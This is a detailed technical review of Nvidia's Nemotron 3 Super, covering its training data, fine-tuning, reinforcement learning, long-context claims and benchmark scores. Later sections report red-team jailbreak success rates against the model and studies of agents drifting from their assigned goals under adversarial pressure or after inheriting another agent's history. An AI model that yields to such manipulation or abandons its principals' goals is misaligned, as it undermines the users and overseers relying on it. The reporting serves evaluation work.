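The collection held about 10 trillion distinct tokens, so the model trained on each one 2.5 times on average. Nvidia gave good sources more weight, so they were repeated more often than average. The technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super*, divides the material into 16 categories. The largest part is web pages, some of them rewritten by language models. The rest includes code, mathematics, academic texts, Wikipedia and examples in the style of fine-tuning data.

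Nvidia used a broad mixture of data for the first 20 trillion tokens, or 80% of the run, then shifted to mostly high-quality sources such as Wikipedia for the last 5 trillion. During this second phase, it also cut the learning rate, which sets how much each batch changes the weights, to a hundredth of its peak. Nano, a smaller model, switched to its better data only after 94% of its training, according to its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

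For some of the new data, Nvidia extracted 91 programming concepts from HumanEval, a well-known coding benchmark, and had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B write Python problems that combined up to four of them. The larger GPT-OSS-120B then solved the problems, and about 15 million remained after cleaning. The HumanEval score that Nvidia reports for the base model may partly reflect training on these similar problems. The technical report describes a check that removed overlaps with HumanEval from a much smaller set of algorithm problems, but it describes no such check for the larger set.

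Another 3.5 million synthetic questions are modeled on the training questions for MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. In a trial on Nano, adding them raised the MMLU score from 77.22 to 77.51. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 53.3 to 56.7, a gain of only one problem out of 30.

The final base model is an average of several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that Nvidia saved every 25 billion tokens. While the learning rate is high, each checkpoint is off in a slightly different direction, and averaging cancels some of these errors. Nvidia tried weighted averages over the last 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens. For most of the run, the best of the three scored 2 to 4 points higher than the latest checkpoint across 12 tests, although picking the best on the same tests slightly overstates the gain.

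Averaging checkpoints also let Nvidia assess the model's quality during training without separate runs at a falling learning rate. Nvidia estimates that this could save as much computation as training on 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of pretraining. The advantage of averaging had mostly disappeared by the end of the run, but Nvidia still chose an average of checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens as the base model. Pretraining ended with a short phase of training on long texts.

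### Two stages of supervised fine-tuning

Nvidia fine-tuned Super on about 7 million examples from a collection of 40 million, according to its developer post. Nano had more than 18 million examples, but a much larger share of Super's examples involved agentic work.

A first attempt with a single stage made the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short answer, such as finding one error code in a long log. The fault lay in how the training software averaged the loss over the example answers. Nvidia therefore split fine-tuning into two stages with different averages:

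Stage one: L = (total loss over all answer tokens) / (number of answer tokens)

Stage two: L = average over conversations of (loss of the answer / its number of tokens)

If a batch has two answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 10,000, the long answer gets 99% of the weight in stage one because every token counts equally. In stage two, each answer gets half. If the loss per token is 2.0 for the short answer and 0.5 for the long one, the batch loss is about 0.51 in stage one and 1.25 in stage two. Halving the short answer's loss would lower the stage-one loss by only 0.01 but the stage-two loss by 0.5. Training with the stage-one formula alone therefore does little to reward correct short answers.

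Stage one built up long reasoning, and Nvidia says stage two restored performance on short answers without losing the long reasoning. Nvidia doesn't publish scores from before and after. Stage two also added examples of up to 512,000 tokens, so the new formula may not explain all of the improvement. But Nvidia kept the two-stage procedure for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*.

### Learning from other models' work

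For most agentic skills, Nvidia had an existing open model do a task, recorded each action and result, and trained Super to imitate the record.

| Skill | Models that did the work | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service with tools | Qwen3, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models | 279,116 conversations |
| General tool use | DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 | 1.5 million records |
| Command-line work | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84,864 records |
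| Coding assistants | Qwen3-Coder-480B, MiniMax-M2.5 | up to 28,000 tasks |
| Repairing software | Qwen3-Coder-480B | real bug reports from GitHub |
| Web search | MiniMax-M2 | about 12 tool calls per search |

The customer service conversations cover 838 domains, while Nano was trained on 15,588 conversations in five. To make the new conversations, Nvidia had models generate a type of business, then its policies and software tools, and then customers with particular requests. Models simulated the conversation for each request 16 times, and another model judged both the outcome and the steps. Nvidia kept successful conversations, but only from requests that produced both successes and failures, which removed the easiest requests and those that never succeeded.

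The search questions began as chains of four to eight facts in Wikidata, a public database. A model turned each chain into a question and then disguised the intermediate facts, so that the solver had to work out what to look for first. For the general tool-use data, a language model simulated the tools by making up a plausible result for each call. This makes it easy to produce many varied examples, but real software fails in ways that a simulation may not reproduce.

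Nvidia trained Super partly on programs, financial analyses and short reasoning examples generated by GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two models in its benchmark comparison. The other, Qwen3.5-122B, isn't named as a source of training data, but older Qwen models are. Someone choosing a model can still rely on the scores, since it doesn't matter to a user where a skill came from. But the scores are weaker evidence that Nvidia's architecture or training methods are better than its rivals', because Super was trained partly on the output of their models.

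A student model can surpass the teachers it imitates, in this case because Nvidia filtered out many failed attempts and later used reinforcement learning to reward Super for its own successes. Imitation can also pass on unwanted habits. When Nvidia audited the data for Nano, whose chat data Super reuses, it found that some teacher models occasionally promoted nationalistic narratives. It removed examples containing phrases such as "our party", but this method catches only explicit wording.

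### Reasoning modes and the token budget

In its regular mode, Super reasons at the length it learned in training. Users can also choose a low-effort mode, with shorter reasoning for easier questions, or turn reasoning off. To teach the off mode, Nvidia removed the reasoning from a random 3% of the fine-tuning examples. For the low-effort mode, it added examples that GPT-OSS-120B had written in its own low-effort mode, which made up about 2% of the total. In reinforcement learning, 2% and later 1% of the prompts used the low-effort mode, and the reward depended on both the correctness and the length of the answer. These prompts covered only mathematics, science and, at first, programming, but Nvidia says the mode improved on a wide range of tests.

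A separate token budget, which works with the regular and low-effort modes, limits the number of reasoning tokens. When the model reaches the limit, it has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far. A model trained only on complete reasoning may handle a sudden cut-off badly, so Nvidia collected Super's own responses, cut off 12% of the reasoning passages at random points, and trained the model on these responses for 350 steps.

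Like Nano, Super keeps its reasoning while it makes a series of tool calls, but the software drops that reasoning when the user sends a new message. An agent can therefore build on its earlier reasoning within a task without carrying all of it through a long conversation.

### Reinforcement learning in three stages

Nvidia uses the term "environment" for a set of tasks and the automatic scorer that rates the model's attempts. The first stage used 21 environments, covering mathematics, programming, science, instruction following, long documents, puzzles, safety and several kinds of tool use. Nvidia trained the model on all of them together because training on one at a time made it much worse at other tasks. The company left out tasks that the fine-tuned model always solved and moved from easier tasks to harder ones.

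The method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, Super wrote 16 answers, and the software compared each answer's reward with those of the other 15:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantages are:

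| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

In GRPO, a rare success within a group has a strong effect on the model, while a group with 16 identical results provides no training signal. GRPO doesn't identify which step made an answer right, so every token in a successful answer gets the same credit, including tokens from any poor reasoning.

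Each update used 256 prompts with 16 answers each, for a total of 4,096. Nvidia counts about 1.2 million attempts in total, which would be about 290 updates of this size. Some chips generated answers while others updated the model, so that training didn't have to wait for the slowest tasks. An answer could therefore begin with one version of the model and end with the next. To keep the mismatch small, Nvidia let the generating chips fall at most one version behind.

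The second stage trained Super to repair software. Super received a bug report and a copy of the program's code, explored and edited the files, and submitted a change. The reward was 1 if the change passed the project's tests and 0 otherwise. These attempts took much longer than mathematics problems, so Nvidia ran them separately. Nvidia used OpenHands, a common harness for coding agents, and imitated the tool formats of two others, Claude Code and Codex, so that Super wouldn't depend on one set of tools.

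The agents shared machines with the training software, so a command to stop all running programs could have stopped the training too. Nvidia blocked such commands and suggested safer ones to the model.

The last stage used the 235-billion-parameter reward model, trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, because conversation has no equivalent of a software test. Nvidia had also used this reward model during the first stage. For Super, Nvidia added written principles on topics such as safety and the model's identity. The basic method comes from Nano, where the reward model read two answers at a time, scored each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and picked the better one. To compare 16 answers, Nvidia arranged them in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

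In Nano's training, this reward led to longer and longer reasoning, even though the reward model received only the final answers. Nvidia added a bonus for answers shorter than others in the same group, which cut the length by 30% without reducing accuracy. After the three stages, Nvidia retrained only the module that drafts several tokens at once.

### PivotRL

A full attempt at an agentic task can take dozens of turns, so reinforcement learning requires a lot of compute. Training a model to imitate recorded work requires much less but can damage its other skills. Yi and colleagues (2026), most of them at Nvidia, propose a compromise in *PivotRL*, which Nvidia used for all of Super's agentic domains in the first stage.

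PivotRL starts from recorded expert work. Suppose an expert agent restarted a server in ten turns and read a log file in the fourth. The model receives the first three turns and generates several candidates for the next action. A scorer accepts any candidate that does the same job as the expert's action, such as a different command that shows the same log. If the model always succeeds or always fails, the turn is useless for GRPO. Yi and colleagues found that 71% of randomly chosen turns were useless for this reason. They trained the model only on turns with mixed results and a low success rate, which they call pivots. Each attempt takes one turn instead of a whole task.

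They tested the method on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, training it separately for four skills, and compared PivotRL with imitation of the same records:

| Test | Before | Imitation | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 44.35 | 58.44 | 63.81 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 19.07 | 37.40 | 32.67 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 5.42 | 13.75 | 20.00 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 2.50 | 1.50 | 11.30 |

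PivotRL did better on three tests but worse on software repair. The worse result may be because the scorer for software repair checked only whether the model chose the same tool as the expert, not how the model used it.

On eight tests unrelated to the training, imitation lowered scores by an average of 9.83 points, while PivotRL raised them by 0.21. After training on command-line work, the AIME 2025 score fell from 86.04 to 21.56 with imitation and to 82.92 with PivotRL.

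Yi and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for this. Let ρ be the probability that the original model picks an acceptable action. If training maximises the reward minus β times a penalty for departing from the original model, the new probability is:

q = ρe^(1/β) / (1 − ρ + ρe^(1/β))

With ρ = 0.2 and β = 1, q is about 0.40. All acceptable actions become about twice as likely and all others about a quarter less likely, so the order within each group stays the same. Imitation instead pushes the model towards one particular action. The proof treats each situation separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them. The proof therefore makes the result plausible, while the evidence that other skills survive comes from the experiments.

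Both parts of the method seem to help. On τ²-Bench, training on random turns instead of pivots lowered the score from 63.81 to 59.68. Also requiring an exact match with the expert's action lowered it further to 57.34, slightly below the score from imitation.

In software repair, PivotRL reached 32.67% after about 133,000 turns, while reinforcement learning on whole tasks needed about 542,000 turns and 5.5 times as much time. However, imitation on the same records reached a higher score than PivotRL.

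The results for Super itself are less informative because the stage that included PivotRL also trained reasoning and chat by other means, so the whole gain can't be attributed to PivotRL. Between fine-tuning and the end of that stage, Super's score rose from 48.00 to 64.00 on τ²-Bench, from 12.87 to 61.33 on SWE-Bench Verified, from 23.33 to 34.17 on Terminal-Bench and from 13.03 to 25.04 on BrowseComp. The finished model's published SWE-Bench score with OpenHands is 60.47. If the test settings were the same, the separate software stage did not measurably improve the SWE-Bench score.

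Nvidia changed the recipe considerably for later models. For Ultra, it trained specialised teacher models and had the main model learn from their evaluations of its own answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the same technique for Super's successor, which started from Super's weights and was first trained on a trillion tokens with Ultra as its teacher. Nvidia also trained the successor on 65.4 billion tokens of software projects and agent records before fine-tuning. In a controlled comparison, this raised the SWE-Bench Verified score with the Codex harness from 48.4% to 61.8%. Super had no such stage, so its coding skills probably had room to improve before reinforcement learning began.

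### Safety training and independent tests

Super's safety training examples cover harmful requests, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, demographic bias and copyrighted text. Nvidia used labels and small classifiers to choose the kind of response for each prompt. The model might refuse with a short explanation, point to a source of help, or answer the harmless part of a request and ignore malicious instructions hidden in it. The example answers include brief reasoning about why the request could be unsafe. Nvidia then removed unsafe answers with a filter that its catalogue page describes as a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 4B.

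Nvidia added two safety environments to the reinforcement learning stage. One discouraged the model from refusing harmless requests, and the other trained it to resist manipulation. For the second, Nvidia used an automated process to find prompts that often defeated an early version of Super. This should make the training harder than a fixed list of prompts would, but the finished model may have different weaknesses. Nvidia's main benchmark tables for Super contain no safety tests, so they don't show how well this training worked.

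There is little independent evidence. Failure First, a group that tests AI safety and sells related services, reported that 78.6% of its adversarial prompts succeeded against Super, compared with 7.1% against the larger Qwen3.5-397B. The group chose prompts with high past success rates, graded the answers with a simple automatic method, and listed Super at about 230 billion parameters, nearly twice its real size. The result is not a reliable estimate of how often the model fails, but it is a reason to test the model before deploying it.

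Researchers have examined Ultra more closely than Super. Without added defences, Ultra was among the most vulnerable agents tested in *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), but protective software designed for each type of task blocked most of the attacks. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from Superagent.sh, found all three open models less safe than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Ultra and Super had different post-training, so neither result applies directly to Super.

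## Context length: what is supported and what is usable

Nemotron 3 Super accepts up to a million tokens, but a model may find a single stated fact anywhere in a text of that length and still fail to combine several facts from a much shorter one. In *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, the blogger nrehiew gives the extreme example of a model that was trained only on texts of 4,000 tokens but accepts a million, and says it probably can't access all of its input.

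A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, or 1,500 pages of 500 words each. Artificial Analysis (2025) collected 234 company reports, legal documents, academic papers and similar texts for its long-document test, AA-LCR. They total 2.98 million tokens, so about 79 documents of average length would fit into a million tokens, though the exact number depends on how a model splits text. In its launch post, Nvidia suggests loading "thousands of pages of reports", but even 2,000 pages would fit only if they averaged about 375 words or fewer.

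### Default settings and providers

Many users get about a quarter of the advertised context length because the default configuration stops at 256K (262,144) tokens. Nvidia says in its model card that it set this default because longer contexts need more memory. To reach a million tokens in vLLM, the operator has to raise the limit and switch on a setting that permits longer contexts. vLLM's guide keeps the 256K limit in its command for a single RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card.

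Hosting companies set similar limits. DeepInfra accepts up to 262,100 tokens of input, according to LLM Stats' *Nemotron 3 Super (120B A12B)*, and LLM Reference's *Nemotron 3 Super-120B-A12B* lists 262,000 for the NVFP4 version at Fireworks. Doubleword's *Nemotron 3 Super 120B* page lists 256K. Anyone who needs the full million tokens would need to check the provider's limit first or run the model themselves.

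Nvidia's examples set different context limits. The vLLM command in the model card limits the server to 262,144 tokens, while the sample settings for OpenCode, a coding agent, set the agent's limit to a million. If someone copies both, the agent could keep adding to its history until the server rejects its requests.

### Training on million-token texts

Nvidia did nearly all of the pretraining on sequences of 8,192 tokens. According to the technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super*, the company then trained the model on 34 billion tokens in sequences of 1,048,576, 128 times as long. That is only about 32,000 sequences. Questions and answers about long documents made up 20% of this data, and the rest came from the high-quality mixture Nvidia had used late in pretraining.

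This stage slightly lowered the model's math scores. To recover them, Nvidia trained the model on another 17 billion tokens, alternating between sequences of a million tokens and sequences of 4,000. Nvidia doesn't report how far the scores fell or how much they recovered. Such declines are common. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared long-context and short-context versions of two model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, and the long-context versions were significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons.

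To make the fine-tuning texts of up to 512,000 tokens, Nvidia grouped documents by topic, joined them together and had a language model write questions that required at least four to seven steps across different documents or sections. Nvidia then generated eight solutions to each question and, from those that agreed with the most common answer, kept the one with the shortest reasoning. Other examples trained the model to go through a text from left to right and count the relevant passages, or to combine information from many records. Nvidia used database queries to compute the correct answers for the examples with records.

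Nvidia doesn't describe using longer texts in post-training, so training at a million tokens seems to have ended with pretraining. Later training on shorter texts can weaken a model's ability to handle texts of that length. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that the successor's retrieval score at a million tokens fell from 79.9 to 33.5 after further training at 256K, then rose to 81.0 after another 9 billion tokens of long-text training. The finished Nemotron 3 Super shows no sign of similar damage.

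### Finding facts: RULER

The retrieval score comes from *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark developed at Nvidia with 13 tasks that software can generate at any length. In one, the software hides this sentence in a long series of essays: "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345." It may also hide a similar sentence that gives 54321 as the number for "large-model". The model then has to give the number for "long-context".

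Some tasks need more than one lookup. For example, statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 are scattered through the text, and the model has to list every variable with the value 12345. In other tasks, the model has to find the most frequent words in a long list, or answer a question using one relevant document among many irrelevant ones.

Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models that all claimed to handle at least 32,000 tokens. Nearly all could find a single hidden sentence, but only about half did satisfactorily on the full set of tasks at 32,000 tokens. Models built on Mamba without attention were far behind Transformers. Super's results are much better, as one would expect from a hybrid that can use attention for exact lookup:

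| Length | Super, base model | Super, finished | Qwen3.5-122B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 92.3 | | | |
| 128K | 88.3 | 97.0 | | |
| 256K | 84.6 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 52.3 |
| 512K | 82.5 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 46.7 |
| 1M | 71.0 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 22.3 |

The base model's score drops by 11.5 points between 512K and a million tokens, compared with 3.6 points for the finished model. Fine-tuning on long documents probably explains part of the improvement, and the finished model can also reason before it answers.

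Super outperforms both rivals at a million tokens, as Nvidia highlights on its release page, but it leads Qwen3.5-122B by only 0.3 points, which is effectively a tie. Nvidia used 100 examples per task, or 1,300 in total if it ran all 13 tasks, so chance could easily produce a one-point difference. The model card lists slightly different scores for Super: 96.3, 95.7 and 91.8.

Nemotron 3 Super has a large lead over GPT-OSS-120B because every test in the comparison exceeds GPT-OSS-120B's official context limit. The OpenAI *gpt-oss-120b* page lists a context window of 131,072 tokens, and the tests range from two to eight times that length. Even the official limit depends on an extension method called YaRN, according to OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card. YaRN rescales the angles that RoPE uses to mark positions, so that longer texts stay closer to the range the model learned in training.

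These scores confirm that GPT-OSS is unsuitable for texts of 256K tokens or more, which its specification already makes clear. They don't show which model retrieves facts better at lengths both support. A score for GPT-OSS at 128K would help, but Nvidia's comparison doesn't include one.

Qwen3.5-122B is a fairer comparison. It supports 262,144 tokens without modification and up to 1,010,000 with YaRN, according to Nvidia's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B* (2026). The 256K test is therefore within its normal range, while the longer ones rely on the extension. If Nvidia's "1M" means 1,048,576 tokens, the 1M test slightly exceeds the extended limit. Qwen's high scores suggest that the extension works well for retrieval. Super has a small practical advantage because it doesn't use RoPE and so has no position settings to rescale.

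### Reasoning across documents: AA-LCR

Each question in AA-LCR comes with a set of documents averaging about 100,000 tokens. The model has to combine information from several documents to work out an answer that none of them states, for example by comparing a financial measure across company reports. The benchmark has 100 questions, 63 of them about company documents. Human testers typically got 40% to 60% right on the first attempt, although every question was answered correctly by at least one tester.

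All three models officially support this length, so AA-LCR is a better basis for comparison than RULER. In Nvidia's report, Super scores 58.3, Qwen3.5-122B 66.9 and GPT-OSS-120B 51.0. Super leads GPT-OSS by about 7 points, compared with 44.5 on RULER at 256K, and trails Qwen by nearly 9 points after tying with it on RULER.

Qwen also leads in Artificial Analysis' own measurements, which Design for Online lists as 60% for Super on its *NVIDIA* page and 66.7% for Qwen3.5-122B on its *Qwen* page. Doubleword lists a later result of 56% for Super. Some of this variation may come from the test settings. In *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations*, a talk on Nvidia's methods, Chlebus points out that AA-LCR scores depend on the maximum response length and on whether truncated responses are marked wrong or excluded. The test has only 100 questions, so each score also has a sampling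 error of about 5 points. Qwen is probably ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

Two models can be equally good at finding facts even if one is worse at reasoning with them. Most RULER questions specify exactly what to look for, while AA-LCR requires the model to decide which facts matter, find them, notice differences in definitions or dates, and combine the results. Small differences at each step add up. For example, if a question takes five steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time answers 59% of such questions correctly, while one that gets each step right 92.3% of the time answers 67%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a gap like the one between Super and Qwen doesn't require a large difference in any single skill.

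Qwen3.5-122B's lead may come from better reasoning or broader knowledge rather than better handling of long texts, since it also does better on some difficult questions with short prompts. Super's smaller share of attention layers may also make it harder to combine details from different documents, a weakness that Waleffe and colleagues saw in some tests of an earlier hybrid. Repeating the AA-LCR questions with only the relevant passages could help separate these explanations. If Qwen's lead stayed the same, long context would not be the cause. Nvidia hasn't published such a test.

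A larger model helps, but perhaps less than expected. Nvidia's model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra lists scores of 94.7 on RULER at a million tokens and 65.4 on AA-LCR. That AA-LCR score is about level with that of Qwen3.5-122B, which has less than a quarter as many parameters. The best models have since scored much higher. Moonshot's Kimi K3 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* with 88.7% in November 2026, although the revised test includes documents as short as 10,000 tokens and its scores may not be directly comparable.

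AA-LCR uses only about a tenth of Super's advertised context, and Nvidia reports no comparable reasoning test near a million tokens. Good performance at 100,000 tokens doesn't guarantee it at greater lengths. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models at both 32K and 128K tokens, and accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. Most also became more likely to invent answers about things that weren't in the documents.

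### Does a long context prevent goal drift?

In its launch post, Nvidia says a million-token window lets agents "retain full workflow state in memory" and so prevents goal drift. This argument is partly sound, because a longer window delays the point at which the software has to shorten the agent's history and may remove instructions the agent still needs.

But agents can also drift well before the window is full. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured drift in contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, on tasks where other goals competed with the original one. All the agents tended to drift more in long tasks that required them to adapt and put them under adversarial pressure. The study also found evidence that agents become more likely to repeat patterns from their context as it grows, so a longer history could make drift worse.

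Newer agents appear to be more reliable. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents managed a fictional hedge fund in a trading simulation and had to maximise its profits. Recent models kept to this goal even under pressure, but when they received the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. This is a risk when small and large models share a project, as Nvidia recommends, because a stronger model that receives a weaker one's full history could repeat its mistakes.

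Super doesn't necessarily retain the full workflow state, because the software running it drops the model's earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message. LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, has a default-on setting that truncates past reasoning to save context space.

*Staying on Task* (2026), the most relevant independent test of Super, examined how reliably eight open-weight models, including Super and Qwen3.5-122B, carry out long series of operations. Average accuracy fell as the context grew towards 128K tokens. At that length, the models did worse on unnumbered rows in the correct order than on shuffled rows with numbers. Keeping their place in a sequence was apparently harder for them than looking up a labelled item.

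The test ran with reasoning turned off, so Super may do better in normal use. It also measured accuracy on set operations, not whether an agent abandons its goal. A direct test of Nvidia's claim would give Super the same long agentic tasks under context limits of 256K and one million tokens, then compare how often it strays from the original instructions.

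## Knowledge and reasoning scores

On tests of knowledge and reasoning, Nemotron 3 Super scores about the same as GPT-OSS-120B and lower than Qwen3.5-122B. Most of the evidence comes from a results table in Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super*. Qwen3.5-122B also scored highest when Artificial Analysis tested all three models independently.

### How Nvidia collected the scores

Nvidia tested Super with its own evaluation software and published the settings for most of the benchmarks. For the two rival models, it used official scores where they existed. Otherwise, it either took scores from public aggregators that had followed the official procedure or ran the tests itself. It doesn't indicate which scores came from which source.

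The same model can get different scores depending on the prompt, the maximum length of its reasoning and the grading software, so a gap of a point or two between a score from Nvidia's software and one from OpenAI's means little. For example, on HMMT, a mathematics tournament for school students, Nvidia lists Qwen at 91.4% without tools and 89.6% with them. Access to tools shouldn't lower the score, so either the two scores come from different test setups or the difference, about half a problem, is due to luck.

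"With tools" means the model can call software, typically a Python interpreter, while it works on an answer. Tools raised Super's score from 79.2% to 82.7% on GPQA and from 18.3% to 22.8% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). GPT-OSS scored 80.1% and 19.0% with tools on the same tests. Nvidia reports no scores with tools for Qwen on either test, so only the scores without tools allow a three-way comparison.

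### How much of a score is chance

Because a model's choice of tokens is partly random, it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers reduce this noise by running each problem several times and reporting the share of all attempts that were correct, a measure called pass@1. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, for example, specifies five attempts per question for one test of instruction following. Super's exact score on the 30 problems of AIME25 is 90.21%. That fits 433 correct answers out of 480, or 16 attempts per problem. (A multiple of 16 would also fit.)

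Repetition removes only the luck of the attempts. The choice of problems is also partly luck, and another 30 of the same general difficulty might suit the model better or worse. For one attempt at each of n problems, with an average success rate of p, the standard error is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 30, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points, so the usual 95% range is about 11 points either way. How much 16 attempts per problem reduce this error depends on the problems. If Super had the same 90% chance on every problem, 16 attempts would cut the error to 1.4 points. If it always solved 27 problems and never solved the other three, all 16 rounds would give the same score and the error would stay at 5.5 points. The actual error is presumably between these two values.

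The three models' AIME25 scores are within 2.3 points of each other, less than the 3.3 points that one problem is worth. Comparing models on the same problems cancels some of the noise, but the differences are still too small to rank the models.

Larger tests measure scores more precisely. With 198 questions, the size of GPQA's standard "Diamond" set, the standard error at Super's score is 2.9 points. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, it is 0.3 points.

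### Contest problems and factual knowledge

These are Nvidia's scores without tools, in percent:

| Test | Content | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3.5-122B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 83.7 | 86.7 | 81.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.1 |
| HLE | Very hard questions written by experts | 18.3 | 25.3 | 14.9 |
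| AIME25 | Contest mathematics | 90.2 | 90.4 | 92.5 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | Contest mathematics | 93.7 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Contest programming, July to December 2024 | 81.2 | 78.9 | 88.0 |
| SciCode | Short programs for scientific research | 42.1 | 42.0 | 39.0 |

Super is level with Qwen or a little ahead on contest mathematics and programming, but trails by about 7 points on both GPQA and HLE. On HLE, Qwen answers nearly 40% more questions correctly. Nvidia says Super lags "slightly" behind Qwen on reasoning, which undersells Super's mathematics and programming results and understates the gaps on GPQA and HLE. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap. The GPQA difference is about twice its standard error, even without accounting for both models having answered the same questions, and HLE is a much larger test.

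Qwen's advantage is in tests that require a lot of specialist knowledge. The training data are a more likely cause than size, since the two models have almost the same number of total parameters and Qwen uses slightly fewer for each token. Nvidia's results aren't enough to confirm this. Nvidia's reinforcement learning also works well for contest problems because software can check the answers, but it is harder to teach a model thousands of obscure facts that way.

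Another weakness of the contest results is that Super's pretraining data could include the problems and their published solutions. The data run to June 2025, whereas AIME25 and HMMT took place in February 2025 and the LiveCodeBench problems are older. In Nvidia's tests, Super scored 81.2% on these LiveCodeBench problems and 78.7% on a newer set, from August 2024 to May 2025. The newer problems may be harder, so the drop isn't evidence of memorisation, but it shows that LiveCodeBench scores are comparable only if the problems come from the same months.

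Super scores higher than GPT-OSS on MMLU-Pro and HLE, which test knowledge, but nearly 7 points lower on contest programming. Their GPQA scores are less than a point apart.

### Instructions, chat and languages

| Test | Content | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3.5-122B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Precise instructions that software can check | 72.6 | 73.8 | 68.3 |
| Multi-Challenge | Instructions that apply over several turns | 55.2 | 61.5 | 58.3 |
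| Arena-Hard-V2 | Difficult user requests, with a language model as judge | 73.9 | 75.2 | 90.3 |
| MMLU-ProX | MMLU-Pro questions in several languages | 79.4 | 85.1 | 76.6 |
| WMT24++ | Translation from English | 86.7 | 87.8 | 88.9 |

Nvidia calls Super competitive with both rivals on all three tests of chat and instruction following. That is fair for IFBench but hard to justify for Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-OSS is 16 points ahead, although language-model judges can be biased toward a particular style or length of answer. The Multi-Challenge result is more concerning for developers of agents, because Super scores below both rivals at following earlier instructions in a conversation.

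In Nvidia's own multilingual results, Super trails both GPT-OSS and Qwen on WMT24++. On MMLU-ProX, it beats GPT-OSS but trails Qwen by nearly 6 points. These scores contradict Nvidia's claim that Super "matches or outperforms the baseline models" on both tests. Nvidia doesn't list the languages behind the averages, so anyone who needs a language outside the seven that Super supports would need to test it directly.

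Across the 12 tests in the two tables, Super scores higher than Qwen on three, one of them by 0.05 points. It scores higher than GPT-OSS on six and lower on the other six. Nvidia's conclusion that Super has higher accuracy than GPT-OSS "across a wide range of tasks" therefore depends mostly on the agentic and long-context results.

### The base model

Nvidia compared Super's base model, before any fine-tuning, with two other base models from 2025, GLM-4.5-Air-Base and Ling-flash-Base-2.0. Super scored highest on 16 of the 18 tests that didn't involve long texts. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 75.7%, against 58.2% for GLM and 62.1% for Ling. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 84.8%, against 50.4% for GLM and 63.8% for Ling. On the other two tests, Ling led by less than 0.1 points on simple word problems, and GLM led by nearly 5 points on WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

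This comparison is better controlled in one respect than the one for the finished models, because Nvidia applied the same changes to the test software for all three models here. But Super's pretraining data included question-and-answer material in the style of fine-tuning data, which probably helped it on these tests. A lead over these two models is also not evidence of how Super compares with Qwen3.5 or GPT-OSS.

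The base model's 53.3% on AIME 2024 is a pass@32 score, which counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts is correct. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would get credit for it about 81% of the time (1 − 0.95³²). The finished model's 90.2% on AIME25 is an average over single attempts, which is a much stricter measure.

### The Intelligence Index in March 2026

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one score, using the same procedure for every model. On launch day, Artificial Analysis gave Super a 36, compared with 42 for Qwen3.5-122B and 33 for GPT-OSS-120B. Super's predecessor had scored 19, and Nano had scored 24. Artificial Analysis had access to Super before the release and tested the BF16 weights in the regular reasoning mode.

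These scores are from version 4.0 of the index. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* lists its ten components:

- GDPval-AA, in which agents produce documents and other office work
- τ²-Bench Telecom, which simulates customer service
- Terminal-Bench Hard, which consists of command-line tasks
- SciCode
- AA-LCR, the test of reasoning across long documents
- AA-Omniscience, which covers factual knowledge and how often a model makes up an answer
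- IFBench
- HLE
- GPQA Diamond
- CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems

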